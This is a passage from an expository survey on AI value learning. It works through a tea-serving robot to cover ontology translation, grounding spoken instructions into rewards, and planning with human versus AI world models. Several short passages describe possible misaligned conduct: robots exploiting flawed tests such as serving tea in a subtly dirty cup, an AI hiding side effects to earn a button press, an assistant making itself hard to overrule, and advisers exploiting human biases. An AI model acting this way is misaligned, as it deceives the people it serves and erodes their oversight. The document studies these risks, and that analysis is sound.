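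Depression does much worse in the clinic with two symptoms. In the woman's model, it exactly explains the connection between bad sleep and low mood, but either symptom alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem's bound is therefore 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because depression has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

More symptoms give a better bound if they are grouped. Suppose there are ten, each with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each observable is a group of five. One group then leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls to about 0.09. Grouping matters because the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a die: two batches of 500 rolls give a better bound than 1,000 single rolls.

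Even 0.09 bits would allow the AI's translation to be wrong about depression in up to 4 per cent of patients. The guarantee is also only an average over patients as they arrive at the clinic, so an AI that searches for the treatment with the best translated result might find one that produces patients for whom the translation fails. The two models disagreed about what happens when a treatment makes everyone sleep well, so the condition that both agents make the same predictions no longer holds once treatment starts.

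Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always agree on some quantity and are independent given that quantity. An agent can check whether its own latents are natural without access to anyone else's model, which none of the other proposals allows.

### Ghosts under each proposal

All five proposals handle the cups, provided that Lang and Forré's method is given ratings and a suitable restriction on rewards. They differ more when no good map exists. Suppose the woman believes the ghosts are happy on nights when she leaves out tea and unhappy on other nights, and a happy night is worth 5 to her. The robot's model contains no ghosts. The table compares a robot whose model contains no information about whether tea is outside with one that can see the tea. For Lang and Forré's method, the table assumes that one network represents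 both what happened and what she believes.

| Proposal | No trace of the tea | Robot sees whether tea is outside |
|---|---|---|
| De Blanc | Every night counts as half happy, worth 2.5 | Tea outside counts as happy ghosts |
| Kosoy, experiments | Happy and unhappy nights must have the same reward | Tea outside can carry the reward |
| Kosoy, minimal model | The robot's model is not allowed | Tea outside counts as happy ghosts |
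| Lang and Forré | No reward fits her ratings | Tea outside carries the reward |
| Wentworth and Lorell | No guarantee | Tea outside determines "happy ghosts" |

In the first column, only de Blanc's method returns what looks like a normal translation. Its misfit of about 2.8 doesn't reliably indicate a problem, because the corridor maps translated the goal correctly with a misfit of more than 5. The total misfit grows with the number of states, and de Blanc gives no threshold above which the agent should distrust the result.

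Kosoy's minimal model gives a clearer refusal, but it has drawbacks. If the woman's minimal model requires tea to make ghosts happy, she can never accept a world in which tea makes no difference to them. If it doesn't specify whether tea affects the ghosts' moods, the robot's model fits in two ways, with the ghosts always happy or always unhappy. No observation can distinguish the two, though the tea is wasted in both.

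The second column is more worrying because nothing signals a problem. In the woman's model, happy ghosts and tea outside always go together, so each method can match the ghosts to the tea. The robot then leaves out tea every night, which it calculates is worth 4 after the penalty of 1 for brewing. Leaving out tea is right if she values the ritual, but wrong if she would stop once she learned there were no ghosts.

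Lang and Forré's framework can represent the second possibility because it separates what is true from what she believes. The designer can set the true strength of "happy ghosts" to 0 on every night, and the believed strength to 1 when she sees tea outside. The robot can still learn from her ratings that she values happy ghosts, but it doesn't count them as a benefit of the tea. This works only if the network that stands in for her represents a belief in ghosts that the robot's own network lacks, and if the designer decides that there are no ghosts.

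## Turning an instruction in words into a goal over the AI's states

A person can tell a robot what she wants, for example "Bring me hot tea in a clean cup," instead of waiting for it to infer her goals from her actions. But her instruction states the goal in her own concepts, and the robot can act on it only if it has a test on its own states for each concept. Grounding a word means tying it to such a test.

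*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) writes the tests as a labelling function,

L: S → 2^AP,

where AP is a list of basic statements and 2^AP is the set of all selections from that list. For each state, L gives the statements that are true in it. The woman's sentence needs four statements: the drink is tea, it is hot, the cup is clean, and the drink is with her. The robot can then reward itself for states in which all four hold, or pass the labels to a reward machine if the order of events matters.

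Every mismatch between her states and the robot's reappears when we define L. "Hot" is easy to define, because L can return it for every temperature from 60 °C up. "Clean" can't be tested on the robot's original eight states, because they don't record washing. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attributes many failures of agents that work from language to poor grounding rather than poor optimisation. The methods below differ mainly in where they get their tests.

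### Commands as reward functions

Early systems translated a command into a sequence of actions. A robot that turns "bring me tea" into "walk three steps, turn left, put the cup down" fails as soon as somebody moves the table. In 2015, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed translating English commands into reward functions instead. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, describe the approach, which has three steps:

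1. A statistical translation model, of the kind that translates between human languages, turns the command into a reward template with conditions. "Take the block to the blue room" becomes "block in room", on the condition that the room is blue.
2. Another program looks for objects in the present surroundings that meet the conditions.
3. A planner works out how to earn the reward.

For the tea, the template would be "drink with person", and the conditions would be that the drink is hot tea and the cup is clean. Keeping the conditions separate from particular objects matters because cup 3 may be clean today and dirty tomorrow. This separation also lets the same language model serve robots with different bodies, as long as their rewards use the same template language.

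In the simplest version of the second step, a table lists which object meets each condition. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) uses such a table and notes that it fails when several objects share an attribute. For example, if two clean cups are on the shelf, the table has no single entry for "clean cup".

The reward function can be a neural network instead of a template. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, used inverse reinforcement learning to train one that takes a command and gives a reward for what the agent sees. These rewards carried over to new tasks and environments, while a network that learned to turn commands directly into actions did poorly.

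### What level of detail does the speaker mean?

Instructions also differ in how finely they describe the world. Arumugam and colleagues quote an expert teaching someone to drive a forklift, who said both "Grab a pallet" and "Tilt back a little bit" within half a minute. The two instructions belong to different state abstractions.

Their test was a simulated robot that moves between coloured rooms and pushes objects. They gave it three state spaces. The finest has individual grid positions, the middle one has only rooms and doors, and the coarsest has only rooms. For a command c, the system looks for the level l and reward function m with the highest joint probability:

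(l, m) = argmax P(l, m | c).

Online participants watched videos of ten tasks and wrote a command for each at a set level of detail, which gave 3,047 commands. When Arumugam and colleagues trained a neural network on commands from only one level, it did badly on commands from the other levels. The table shows how often the network chose the right reward function.

| Trained on | Tested on positions | Tested on rooms and doors | Tested on rooms |
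|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 78% | 28% | 23% |
| Rooms and doors | 33% | 83% | 75% |
| Rooms | 14% | 59% | 88% |

A network that inferred the level together with the reward chose the right level for 96 per cent of commands and the right reward for 80 per cent. The statistical translation model chose the right level for 80 per cent and the right reward for 27 per cent. Knowing the level also saves planning time. In an enlarged version of the world, the robot could start moving within a second on 90 per cent of tasks, whereas a planner that used only grid positions needed more than 20 seconds on half the tasks.

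The wording of a command therefore gives evidence, often missing from behaviour alone, about which states the speaker has in mind. If the woman asks for "hot tea" rather than "tea at 70 degrees", she is probably thinking in groups of temperatures. But the system can only choose among levels of abstraction that a designer has already built. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that future work use what people say to learn which levels a robot should have.

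More detailed instructions don't always help the agent. A coarse command such as "clean the shoes" leaves it to infer which shoes to clean and how, as *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) points out, and step-by-step instructions leave it less to infer. But the benchmark, which varies the detail of instructions for the same task, reports a U-shaped effect, so over part of the range more detail made performance worse. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that longer specifications don't necessarily improve grounding, which depends on how precisely the words map onto the agent's states, actions and rewards.

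### Commands about order and history

Many instructions concern the order of events, such as "wash the cup before you pour the tea". Researchers usually translate these into linear temporal logic, whose statements are about sequences of states. Besides "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), it has these operators:

- F p means that p holds at some time, now or later.
- G p means that p always holds.
- p U q means that p holds at least until q does, and that q does hold at some time.

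Training a system to translate commands into logical formulas used to take thousands of human-labelled examples. Patel, Pavlick and Tellex showed in 2020 that a system could instead learn from commands paired with examples of behaviour that satisfied them. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) reported competitive accuracy with at most 12 human-labelled examples.

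Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, built a system called Lang2LTL for commands about moving around a city or a building. It starts with a database in which each landmark has a text description and a test f: S → {0, 1}, which gives 1 if the robot is at the landmark. Given the command "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank", it works as follows:

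1. The language model GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to landmarks, here "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A second model turns each phrase and each description in the database into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system matches each phrase to the landmark whose list points in the most similar direction.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which leaves "Go to A, but only after B". A smaller language model, trained on such sentences, translates this into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
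4. It puts the landmarks back into the formula and passes it to a planner.

Because letters stand in for landmark names, the translator doesn't have to learn the names, so the system can move to a new city without retraining. The planner turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks progress, much like a reward machine.

"Bring me hot tea, but wash the cup first" has the same form, F served ∧ (¬served U washed). But this formula allows a robot to wash the cup, let a guest drink from it, and then serve her, which isn't quite what she means by a clean cup. If the task ends when she gets her tea, F (washed ∧ (¬used U served)) is closer, because it requires that nobody uses the cup between the washing and the serving. A translator has to infer this from the word "clean", which doesn't refer to washing or order.

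Liu and colleagues tested the system on 2,100 commands in 21 cities that it had not seen. It found the right phrases 98 per cent of the time and matched them to the right landmarks 98 per cent of the time. Overall, it got 82 per cent of commands right, so most errors probably came from translating sentence structure. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent on street commands that online workers had written for an earlier system. On commands from the world of coloured rooms, it scored 78 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for a model trained on that world.

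On a real robot, Lang2LTL correctly interpreted 52 commands. Twelve of these were impossible, and the planner detected this and stopped. A system in which a language model writes the robot's program directly behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and never explicitly recognised an impossible command. The comparison may favour Lang2LTL, because Liu and colleagues also mention commands that Lang2LTL got wrong, and the other system coped better with unusual phrasing.

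The accuracy on landmarks is encouraging for words like "bank", which a map already provides a test for. It shows little about "clean", because Lang2LTL assumes that the database includes a correct test for every concept. Lang2LTL also always picks the closest match, however poor. If the tea robot's database had entries for "polished cup", "empty cup" and "cup on the table" but none for "clean cup", Lang2LTL would probably match the phrase to "polished cup", and it would not signal an error.

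### Scoring skills and writing reward code

Large language models already contain a lot of knowledge about what people usually mean, for example that someone who asks for tea doesn't want it in a used cup. Methods built on these models differ in how they connect that knowledge to a robot.

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, each with a description in words. For each skill, a language model estimates how useful it would be as the next step in following the instruction, and the robot estimates how likely it is to succeed in the present state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, then scores the list again. Suppose all the cups are dirty and the numbers are these:

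| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a clean cup | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Wash a cup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pour the tea | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot washes a cup, and picking up a clean one then becomes likely to succeed. The language model gets no information about the cups, so only the estimate of 0.1 depends on whether a cup is actually clean. If the robot can't detect dirt, that estimate may be 0.9 instead, because picking up cups usually works. The product is then 0.45, and the robot takes a dirty cup.

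Other systems, including Language to Rewards and Eureka, have a language model write the reward function as program code. The model receives the instruction and a list of the variables the program can read. For the tea, it might write a rule that gives a reward of 10 if the temperature is at least 60, the location is the table and the variable for "washed since last use" is true. The robot then plans or trains with that reward, and Eureka also revises the code based on the training results.

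Code has the advantage that people can read it. If the model chose 75 °C as the boundary for "hot", the woman could change the number, which she couldn't do if the boundary were inside a neural network. But the code can refer only to variables on the list. If none of them records cleanliness, the model has to leave that condition out or choose a stand-in, such as whether the cup came from the cupboard.

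### Scoring pictures against words

A model trained on captioned pictures can turn both a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists can serve as the reward. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019) applied an early version of this idea to a computer game by training a network to assign similar lists of numbers to a command and its goal states, then using the network to give an agent extra reward on the way to its goal.

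With a camera, the tea robot could score how well each picture matches "hot tea in a clean cup". No designer has to define "clean", but the score is sometimes wrong, and the robot can search for the cases where it is wrong. Suppose the score has a 10 per cent chance of accepting any dirty cup by mistake, independently of the others. If the robot has ten dirty cups and prefers to avoid washing, there is a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, chance that at least one passes, and the robot then serves the tea in a cup that passed. A reward for the robot to maximise therefore has to be much more accurate than a label that people only read.

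### Using words to choose the state abstraction

A robot can also use language to decide which parts of its state matter. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, begin with a demonstration in which a robot picks up an orange and brings it to a user. The task might be to fetch any object, any fruit, or an orange in particular, and the demonstration doesn't show which. The words "bring me a fruit" settle it. Their method builds a coarse state in three steps:

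1. It turns the camera image into a list of features in words, such as the objects in view and their colours.
2. A language model reads the instruction and decides which features are relevant.
3. The method blanks out everything else in the image.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how to act given the reduced image, including details that are hard to put into words, such as how far to turn an object. The language model's role is to identify what matters.

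Peng and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated tasks in a world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The instructions included "something to drink water out of" and "sweep the block without touching the pan". For comparison, 18 people made the lists of relevant features, either by hand or by correcting GPT-4's list. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, robots that learned from reduced images did better than robots that learned from the full image and the instruction. GPT-4's lists worked about as well as the versions people had corrected and took much less human time.

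The method also helped with new commands. After training on scenes with either a tomato or an apple, the robot saw scenes with both and was told "Bring me a fruit". It again did better with reduced images than with full ones. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the method by making the reduced state also depend on the person's preferences.

The image networks trained on rankings contained the right features but needed 150 rankings to select them, whereas here a sentence does much of the selecting. However, the simulator gave the language model a perfect list of objects and colours, and three of the researchers decided which objects counted as correct. On a real four-legged robot, where other models had to describe the scene, most failures happened because the system found an object but couldn't describe it properly. If the list calls both cups "white mug",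 the language model can't use dirt to tell them apart, even if it knows that dirt matters. Peng and colleagues also say that their features have to be visible in a single scene, so the system can't use "washed since last use" unless the robot has a memory.

### Words as evidence about a reward

All these methods treat a sentence as a specification to carry out. Inverse reinforcement learning can instead treat it as a choice that gives evidence about a reward, as carrying a cup to the table does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the Boltzmann model to such choices. It adds a grounding function ψ, which links each thing the person could have said or done to robot behaviour, and assumes that the person tends to choose whatever leads to behaviour with a high reward. In the paper's example, a natural reward for the sentence "Do not go over the water" is the average reward of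 the paths that stay off the water.

Suppose the woman can say "hot tea" or "hot tea in a clean cup", and "hot tea" gets her a clean cup half the time. If she minds dirt, "hot tea" is worth 2.5 to her and the longer request is worth 10. If she doesn't, both are worth 10. With α at 0.2, she mentions the cup with probability 0.82 if she minds dirt and 0.5 if she doesn't. If the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to her minding, it updates to 0.62 when she mentions the cup and 0.27 when she doesn't.

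Sixty-two per cent seems too low for someone who has just asked for a clean cup. People rarely add words for no reason, so a robot should probably use a higher α for speech than for behaviour. The robot can also learn from a request that doesn't mention cleanliness, but it may misread the omission. If she assumes that nobody would serve tea in a dirty cup, she has no reason to ask for a clean one, and her silence is no evidence that she doesn't mind.

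### Inferring the goal from words and actions together

Short requests make sense mainly because of what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, add speech to an assistance game in which each possible goal g is a set of states. Their assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the person makes a joint plan π for both of them, follows her own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps of the plan aloud. It updates its beliefs by

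P(g, π | words, actions) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(words | state, π) × P(her action | state, π),

multiplied over the steps so far. The action term is the Boltzmann model again. For the words, CLIPS lists the commands that could summarise the plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to put each one in the words she used.

The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS counted them as part of the human's plan, it could infer from its own inaction that her goal doesn't require its help.

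Suppose the woman says, "Can you pass me that cup?" when a clean cup and a dirty one are equally close. Her request fits both making tea and washing up. But she has just filled the kettle, which has a probability of 0.6 if she is making tea and 0.05 if she is washing up. If the robot initially considered the two equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 92 per cent to tea and passes her the clean cup.

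The researchers wrote 30 problems in a puzzle game and 25 in a simulated household. In the puzzle game, a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, so the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. One hundred people also judged the puzzles. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal and, of the steps it chose to help with, the share that were right.

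| Method | True goal, puzzles | Right help, puzzles | True goal, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not tested |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | not tested |

No method could score 1, because the evidence did not distinguish some goals from others. Actions alone were of little use in the puzzles, where guessing among four gems would score 0.25. GPT-4V, a general model that can read images, did hardly better than guessing, but it dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to current models. An assistant that followed the words literally, without considering why the person said them, chose the right help at most 65 per cent of the time in the puzzles.

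CLIPS also handles some ambiguity that it can't resolve. When a person asked it to unlock "the red door" and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want.

These results depend on a state space that the person and the assistant share completely. The researchers described both worlds in a formal planning language, and every candidate goal is a set of states described in that language. CLIPS works out which cup the woman means but doesn't address what she means by "clean". It also checks every possible goal and plan in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say won't work once there are too many.

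### Asking when unsure

When Lang2LTL finds two branches of the same coffee chain, it picks one at random. Liu and colleagues say the robot should ask which one the user meant. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on what the robot would do without an answer.

Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the woman would accept a quick rinse as cleaning the cup. Rinsing has no penalty, and a full wash has a penalty of 1. If the robot rinses, its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If it washes, it gets 9 whatever she means, so without an answer it washes. If it asks first, it can rinse when that is enough and wash when it isn't, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Asking raises the expected reward by 0.8, so the robot should ask only if the penalty for interrupting her is smaller than that. The gain would be far larger if it could ask once and remember the answer for a year.

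Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave asking questions to future work. Their assistant chooses the action with the lowest average cost over the possible goals, a shortcut that assigns no value to actions whose only benefit is information. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021) treats asking a question as a decision. Its study varied who took the initiative and how detailed the instructions were, to see how both affected the questions a robot asks. In the detailed version, one request to put a part in a cabinet became four smaller instructions, and a robot given only the short request may need to ask about any of the four.

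The robot also needs to know when it is unsure. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses examples with known answers to set a threshold, so that the candidates scoring above it include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. If two candidates remain, the robot has a reason to ask. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies the method to translating instructions into temporal logic. Its guarantee covers the formula, but a correct formula can still contain a bad test for "clean".

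### Does an English word find the concept?

In the comments on Wentworth's essay about latent variables, one reader argued that a very capable AI will understand English well, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want her words to refer to. People could then find the variable that matches a human concept by naming the concept. On this view, the pointers problem is mostly solved, leaving a separate "motivation problem" of making the AI care about the variable.

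The experiments support part of this. GPT-4 picked suitable objects for "something to drink water out of" about as well as people did, and phrases were matched to the right landmark 98 per cent of the time. But in both cases the candidates already had English descriptions, from a simulator or a map. Matching an English phrase to an English label is easier than finding which part of a network's learned model corresponds to the phrase.

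Another commenter replied that the AI and the speaker can use one word for different concepts. An AI's concept of a fusion power generator might include only what makes fusion efficient, while the speaker's also includes safety precautions. This happens with simpler words too. Some of the people who wrote commands for Arumugam and colleagues used "north" for the direction the robot was facing, which was south on the map, and the system interpreted 31 per cent of the commands to go north as commands to go south.

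For "clean", an AI could learn any of three tests that agree on nearly every cup people talk about:

| Cup | Washed since last use | No visible dirt | She would call it clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed and spotless | yes | yes | yes |
| Used and visibly dirty | no | no | no |
| Used, with a film too thin to see | no | yes | yes |
| Washed, with an old stain | yes | no | no |

Ordinary conversation mostly concerns the first two rows, so it gives little evidence about which test the AI has learned. A robot that wants to avoid washing up has a reason to look for cups like the one in the third row.

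A further reply distinguishes two meanings of "understanding English." The AI's concept may apply to the same things as the speaker's, or the AI may be very good at predicting what she will say and do when she uses the word. A model that predicts her perfectly will correctly predict that she calls the cup with the invisible film clean, but that prediction is the wrong test of whether the cup is clean. Better prediction might also lead an AI to the speaker's concept, but nobody in the discussion gave an argument that it must.

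Wentworth's own reply is that even if a matching variable exists, designers have to know which variable it is or have some other way to direct the AI at it. He imagines an AI trained to get a person to press a button. She promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

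The first commenter accepts that knowing what someone means differs from caring about it, but thinks the two need separate names. If an alien shared our concept of happiness but didn't care whether we were happy, its problem would be unlike that of a child who believes in ghosts. Wentworth answers that most ways of making the alien care would still require people to specify what they want. If they trained it with rewards, the rewards would have to favour happiness itself, in every respect that matters, over anything that merely resembles it. He sets aside how to make an AI follow a correct specification, treating that as a different part of the alignment problem.

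A later commenter thinks that language models have settled the practical question. A robot that runs on one, when asked to pass the butter, passes the butter on the table and doesn't look for butter further away. This is a fair description of ordinary requests, and many of the results above agree with it. The replies concern requests where a wrong test and the right one give different results, and systems that benefit from the difference. Suppose the tea robot has an internal variable that perfectly tracks whether anyone has washed the cup, but its training rewarded it whenever the woman said thank you. It would understand her request, know that the film was there, and serve the tea anyway.

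## Which model the assistant should plan with

Suppose the tea robot knows exactly what the woman wants and which cups she would call clean. It still has to predict what its actions will lead to, and here the two of them disagree, because she trusts saucers and it doesn't. It has three ways to proceed:

- It can plan entirely with its own model, after translating her reward onto its own states.
- It can plan entirely with her model.
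- It can predict the world with its own model and her responses with hers.

A variation on the saucer example shows that these can lead to three different actions. As before, finishing the woman's phone call is worth 2 and a hot drink is worth 10, but tea left in the cup will be cold by the end of the call. This time the robot acts first, and she can undo what it does:

- If it serves the tea now, she has to cut the call short to drink it hot. She can instead put a saucer on the cup and keep talking, which has a penalty of 1.
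- If it covers the cup with a saucer, she can finish the call first.
- If it pours the tea into a flask, she can also finish the call, and the tea really will stay hot. But the flask spoils the taste, a penalty of 3. Pouring the tea back and covering it with a saucer has a penalty of 4.

| Robot's action | Value in robot's model if she goes along | Value in her model if she goes along | Value in her model if she undoes it | What she actually gets |
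|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve now | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Cover with a saucer | 2 | 12 | no reason to | 2 |
| Pour into a flask | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

A robot that uses only its own model serves the tea now and expects 10. She covers the cup, finishes her call and finds the tea cold. A robot that uses only her model covers the cup itself, with much the same result. A robot that uses its own model for the tea and hers for her responses chooses the flask. It could do better still by telling her that saucers don't keep tea hot, if she would believe it, because she would drink the tea at once and get 10.

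### The helper-AI problem

Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, turn the combined approach into a game. The human and the AI share the states, the reward and the discount factor, but each has its own dynamics. The AI's are correct. It commits to a policy π_AI at the start, and the human, who sees the commitment, picks whichever policy is best in her model. The AI therefore looks for the π_AI that maximises

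V_AI(π_AI, B(π_AI)), where B(π_AI) is the π_H that maximises V_H(π_AI, π_H).

V_AI is the expected discounted reward under the AI's dynamics, and V_H is the same quantity under the human's dynamics. The AI uses the human's dynamics only to work out B, her best response.

The best such policy is at least as good as one that assumes she shares the AI's model, because the AI could choose that one. It can't beat the best joint plan, which may be unattainable because she won't carry out her part. If the AI wrongly assumes that she shares its model, it falls short of the joint plan by at most 2d/(1 − γ)², where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and d is the distance between the two sets of dynamics, measured as in Viano and colleagues' bound. Like that bound, this one is not very informative unless the models nearly match.

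The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much the AI gains by knowing the human's model. Suppose she responds badly to the AI's naive policy. The AI could switch to the best reply to what she is doing, but she would see the change and might respond differently. It can instead choose at random between the two policies, giving the new one as much probability as it can without changing her response. The guaranteed gain is larger if she prefers that response by a wide margin, and if the AI's change seems unimportant in her model. When γ = 0.95, the formula also subtracts 380 times the size of the change's real effect, so it can easily guarantee no gain.

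Finding the best commitment is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step. In each state, for each action the human might choose, it finds the AI's best random mix of actions that would make her choose it. It then keeps the most valuable result.

They tested the method in two simulations in which the human can override the AI at a penalty. In one, the two share control of a car, and the human overestimates the risk of accidents in the faster lanes. In the other, the two search a 5 × 5 grid for food while maintaining a shelter, and the human overestimates how often movements go wrong. In both, an AI that knew the human's model did considerably better than one that assumed she shared its own model. It also did better than one that simply followed her model.

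When the penalty for overriding was low, the AI that assumed agreement did worse than it would have by following her model, because she overrode it, incurred the penalty, and carried out her own plan. The tea example has the same pattern, with 1 for serving now and 2 for the saucer.

Results approached those of the best joint plan as the penalty for overriding the assistant rose. This is awkward, because an assistant able to set the penalty would have a reason to make itself hard to overrule. The tea robot's flask works only because pouring the tea back is such a nuisance. This counts as help under the model's assumption that the AI's predictions are right.

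### Learning the person's model along the way

The AI in these tests knew the human's model exactly. Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-view Sequential Games*, report that in their experiments an AI could still be useful with inaccurate beliefs about that model. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, have the AI learn the model from the human's overrides. The centaurs in the title are decision-makers that are half human and half AI.

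Their AI proposes one action at a time, and the person either allows it or overrides it. She doesn't know its whole policy. She assumes that from the next step on it will do what she would do, so she overrides a proposal a only if

V_H − Q_H(a) > c.

V_H is the value of her own best action and Q_H(a) is the value of the proposal, both in her model, and c is the penalty for overriding. The woman on the phone follows this rule, except that her penalty depends on what she has to undo. She values serving now at 2 less than the saucer, which is more than the penalty of 1 for undoing it, so she undoes it. She values the flask at 3 less, but the penalty for undoing it is 4, so she accepts it.

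In the food-and-shelter task, every move actually fails with probability 0.1, but the simulated human believed that straight moves fail with probability 0.55 and diagonal moves always fail. The AI inferred both this error and the penalty c in about ten of the 100 steps. It then got more reward than she would have alone, because in some states it could get her to accept a diagonal move.

Çelikok and colleagues also swapped the models, so that the human was right and the AI wrong. An AI that ignored her model did very badly because she kept overriding it. The AI that inferred her model learned to act much as she would, to avoid the penalty they both received for each override. It did this without having to lower its confidence in its own predictions. A person less willing to override it would have corrected it less.

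In another test, the disagreement is about time. A person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and she gives in when she gets close. With a penalty of 0.01 for overriding, she always overrode the AI and got her doughnut. With a penalty of 0.21, the AI tried the direct route, she overruled it, and it then learned to take a detour two steps longer, which she accepted. Çelikok and colleagues treat the doughnut as a mistake because she regrets it afterwards, which is a judgement about her values that can't be derived from her model of the streets.

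The combined approach has more trouble when the human and the AI disagree about how reliable their observations are. In Çelikok and colleagues' example, a rover has to collect good rocks. The AI knows that the rover's sensor works well from a distance, but the human thinks it is nearly useless unless the rover is on top of the rock, so she may not let the AI pick the rock up even after a good reading. The AI could repeat the measurement until she is convinced, but that can take longer than driving to every rock.

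### Advice and reminders

An assistant can also leave every action to the person and only make suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an assistant that has to infer both the person's reward and her biases from how she reacts to its advice. In their model, she first picks an action herself, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that rises with how much better it looks to her.

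They tested this on two problems with simulated people:

- In the first, a person plans a day trip from 100 sights. About half the simulated people refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Over 75 runs, from the 18th interaction onwards, people with an adviser had better trips than people whose assistant learned their preferences and then took over.
- In the second, a person manages stocks of three products, planning with a single guess at demand that may be too high or too low. Over 20 runs of 50 steps, people with advice earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 without help. An assistant that watched for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over knowing the true reward earned 187.6.

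In both problems, an assistant that inferred the person's bias did better than one that assumed a fixed bias or none. The assistant could be wrong about the reward and still do little harm, because people usually turned down bad advice. But De Peuter and Kaski didn't test an assistant with the wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

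Advice of this kind does little to help the woman with the saucer. She thinks serving the tea now is worse than her own plan, so she would take the suggestion less than half the time. To help her through advice, the robot would have to change what she believes.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the assistant a way to do this when the mistaken belief comes from forgetting. The paper's simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, she loses each memory of the object with probability θ, but otherwise acts sensibly on what she remembers. At θ = 0, she looks once and goes straight to the right end. At θ = 0.7, she sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, she guesses without looking.

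An observer who ignored the walker's memory would find her walking back and forth irrational. Zhu and colleagues instead infer θ from her movements. The error in their estimate had fallen by 90 per cent by step 45 and averaged 0.0087 after 100 steps. The observer already knew the maze's dynamics and the form of the forgetting, so it only had to estimate θ.

They then trained an assistant that knew where the goal was. It could stay silent, take a small penalty to remind the person of what she had seen, or take a larger one to tell her what to do. It rarely interrupted people with θ up to 0.3. It gave many more hints of both kinds to people with θ between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on direct instructions from 0.9 upward, because those people would forget a reminder at once. The simulated people always believed a reminder, which real people may not. A reminder that yesterday's covered cup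 went cold would help the woman only if she had forgotten it, not if she remembered it and still trusted saucers.

### Whose beliefs should count?

In most of these studies, the designer decides whose model is correct. The woman has no guarantee about whose model is correct, and Demski argues that this matters in his comment on Wentworth's essay about latent variables. Someone who maximises expected utility does so under her own beliefs. If an AI adopted her utility function but kept its own beliefs, it could pursue plans that she has good reason to reject. Demski's example is an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. She couldn't trust its plans even if it had her values exactly right.

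He therefore wants the AI to use her prior as well as her utility function. Her prior determines both her present opinions and how she would change them in response to evidence. If she would trust the AI's methods of learning about the world, then an AI that started from her prior would trust them too, so it could still use them. On this view, learning a person's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning her values.

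The saucer example shows how this differs from planning with her current model. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that saucers keep tea hot, and thinks that even a working saucer fails one time in ten. Covering the tea is then worth 2 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 10, or about 10.6, slightly more than the 10 for serving it now. While she was out, the robot checked three covered cups, and all had gone cold. Starting from her prior, it now puts the probability that saucers work at about 2 per cent, so covering the tea is worth about 2.2. The robot still needs her current beliefs, though, to predict whether she will put the saucer back on.

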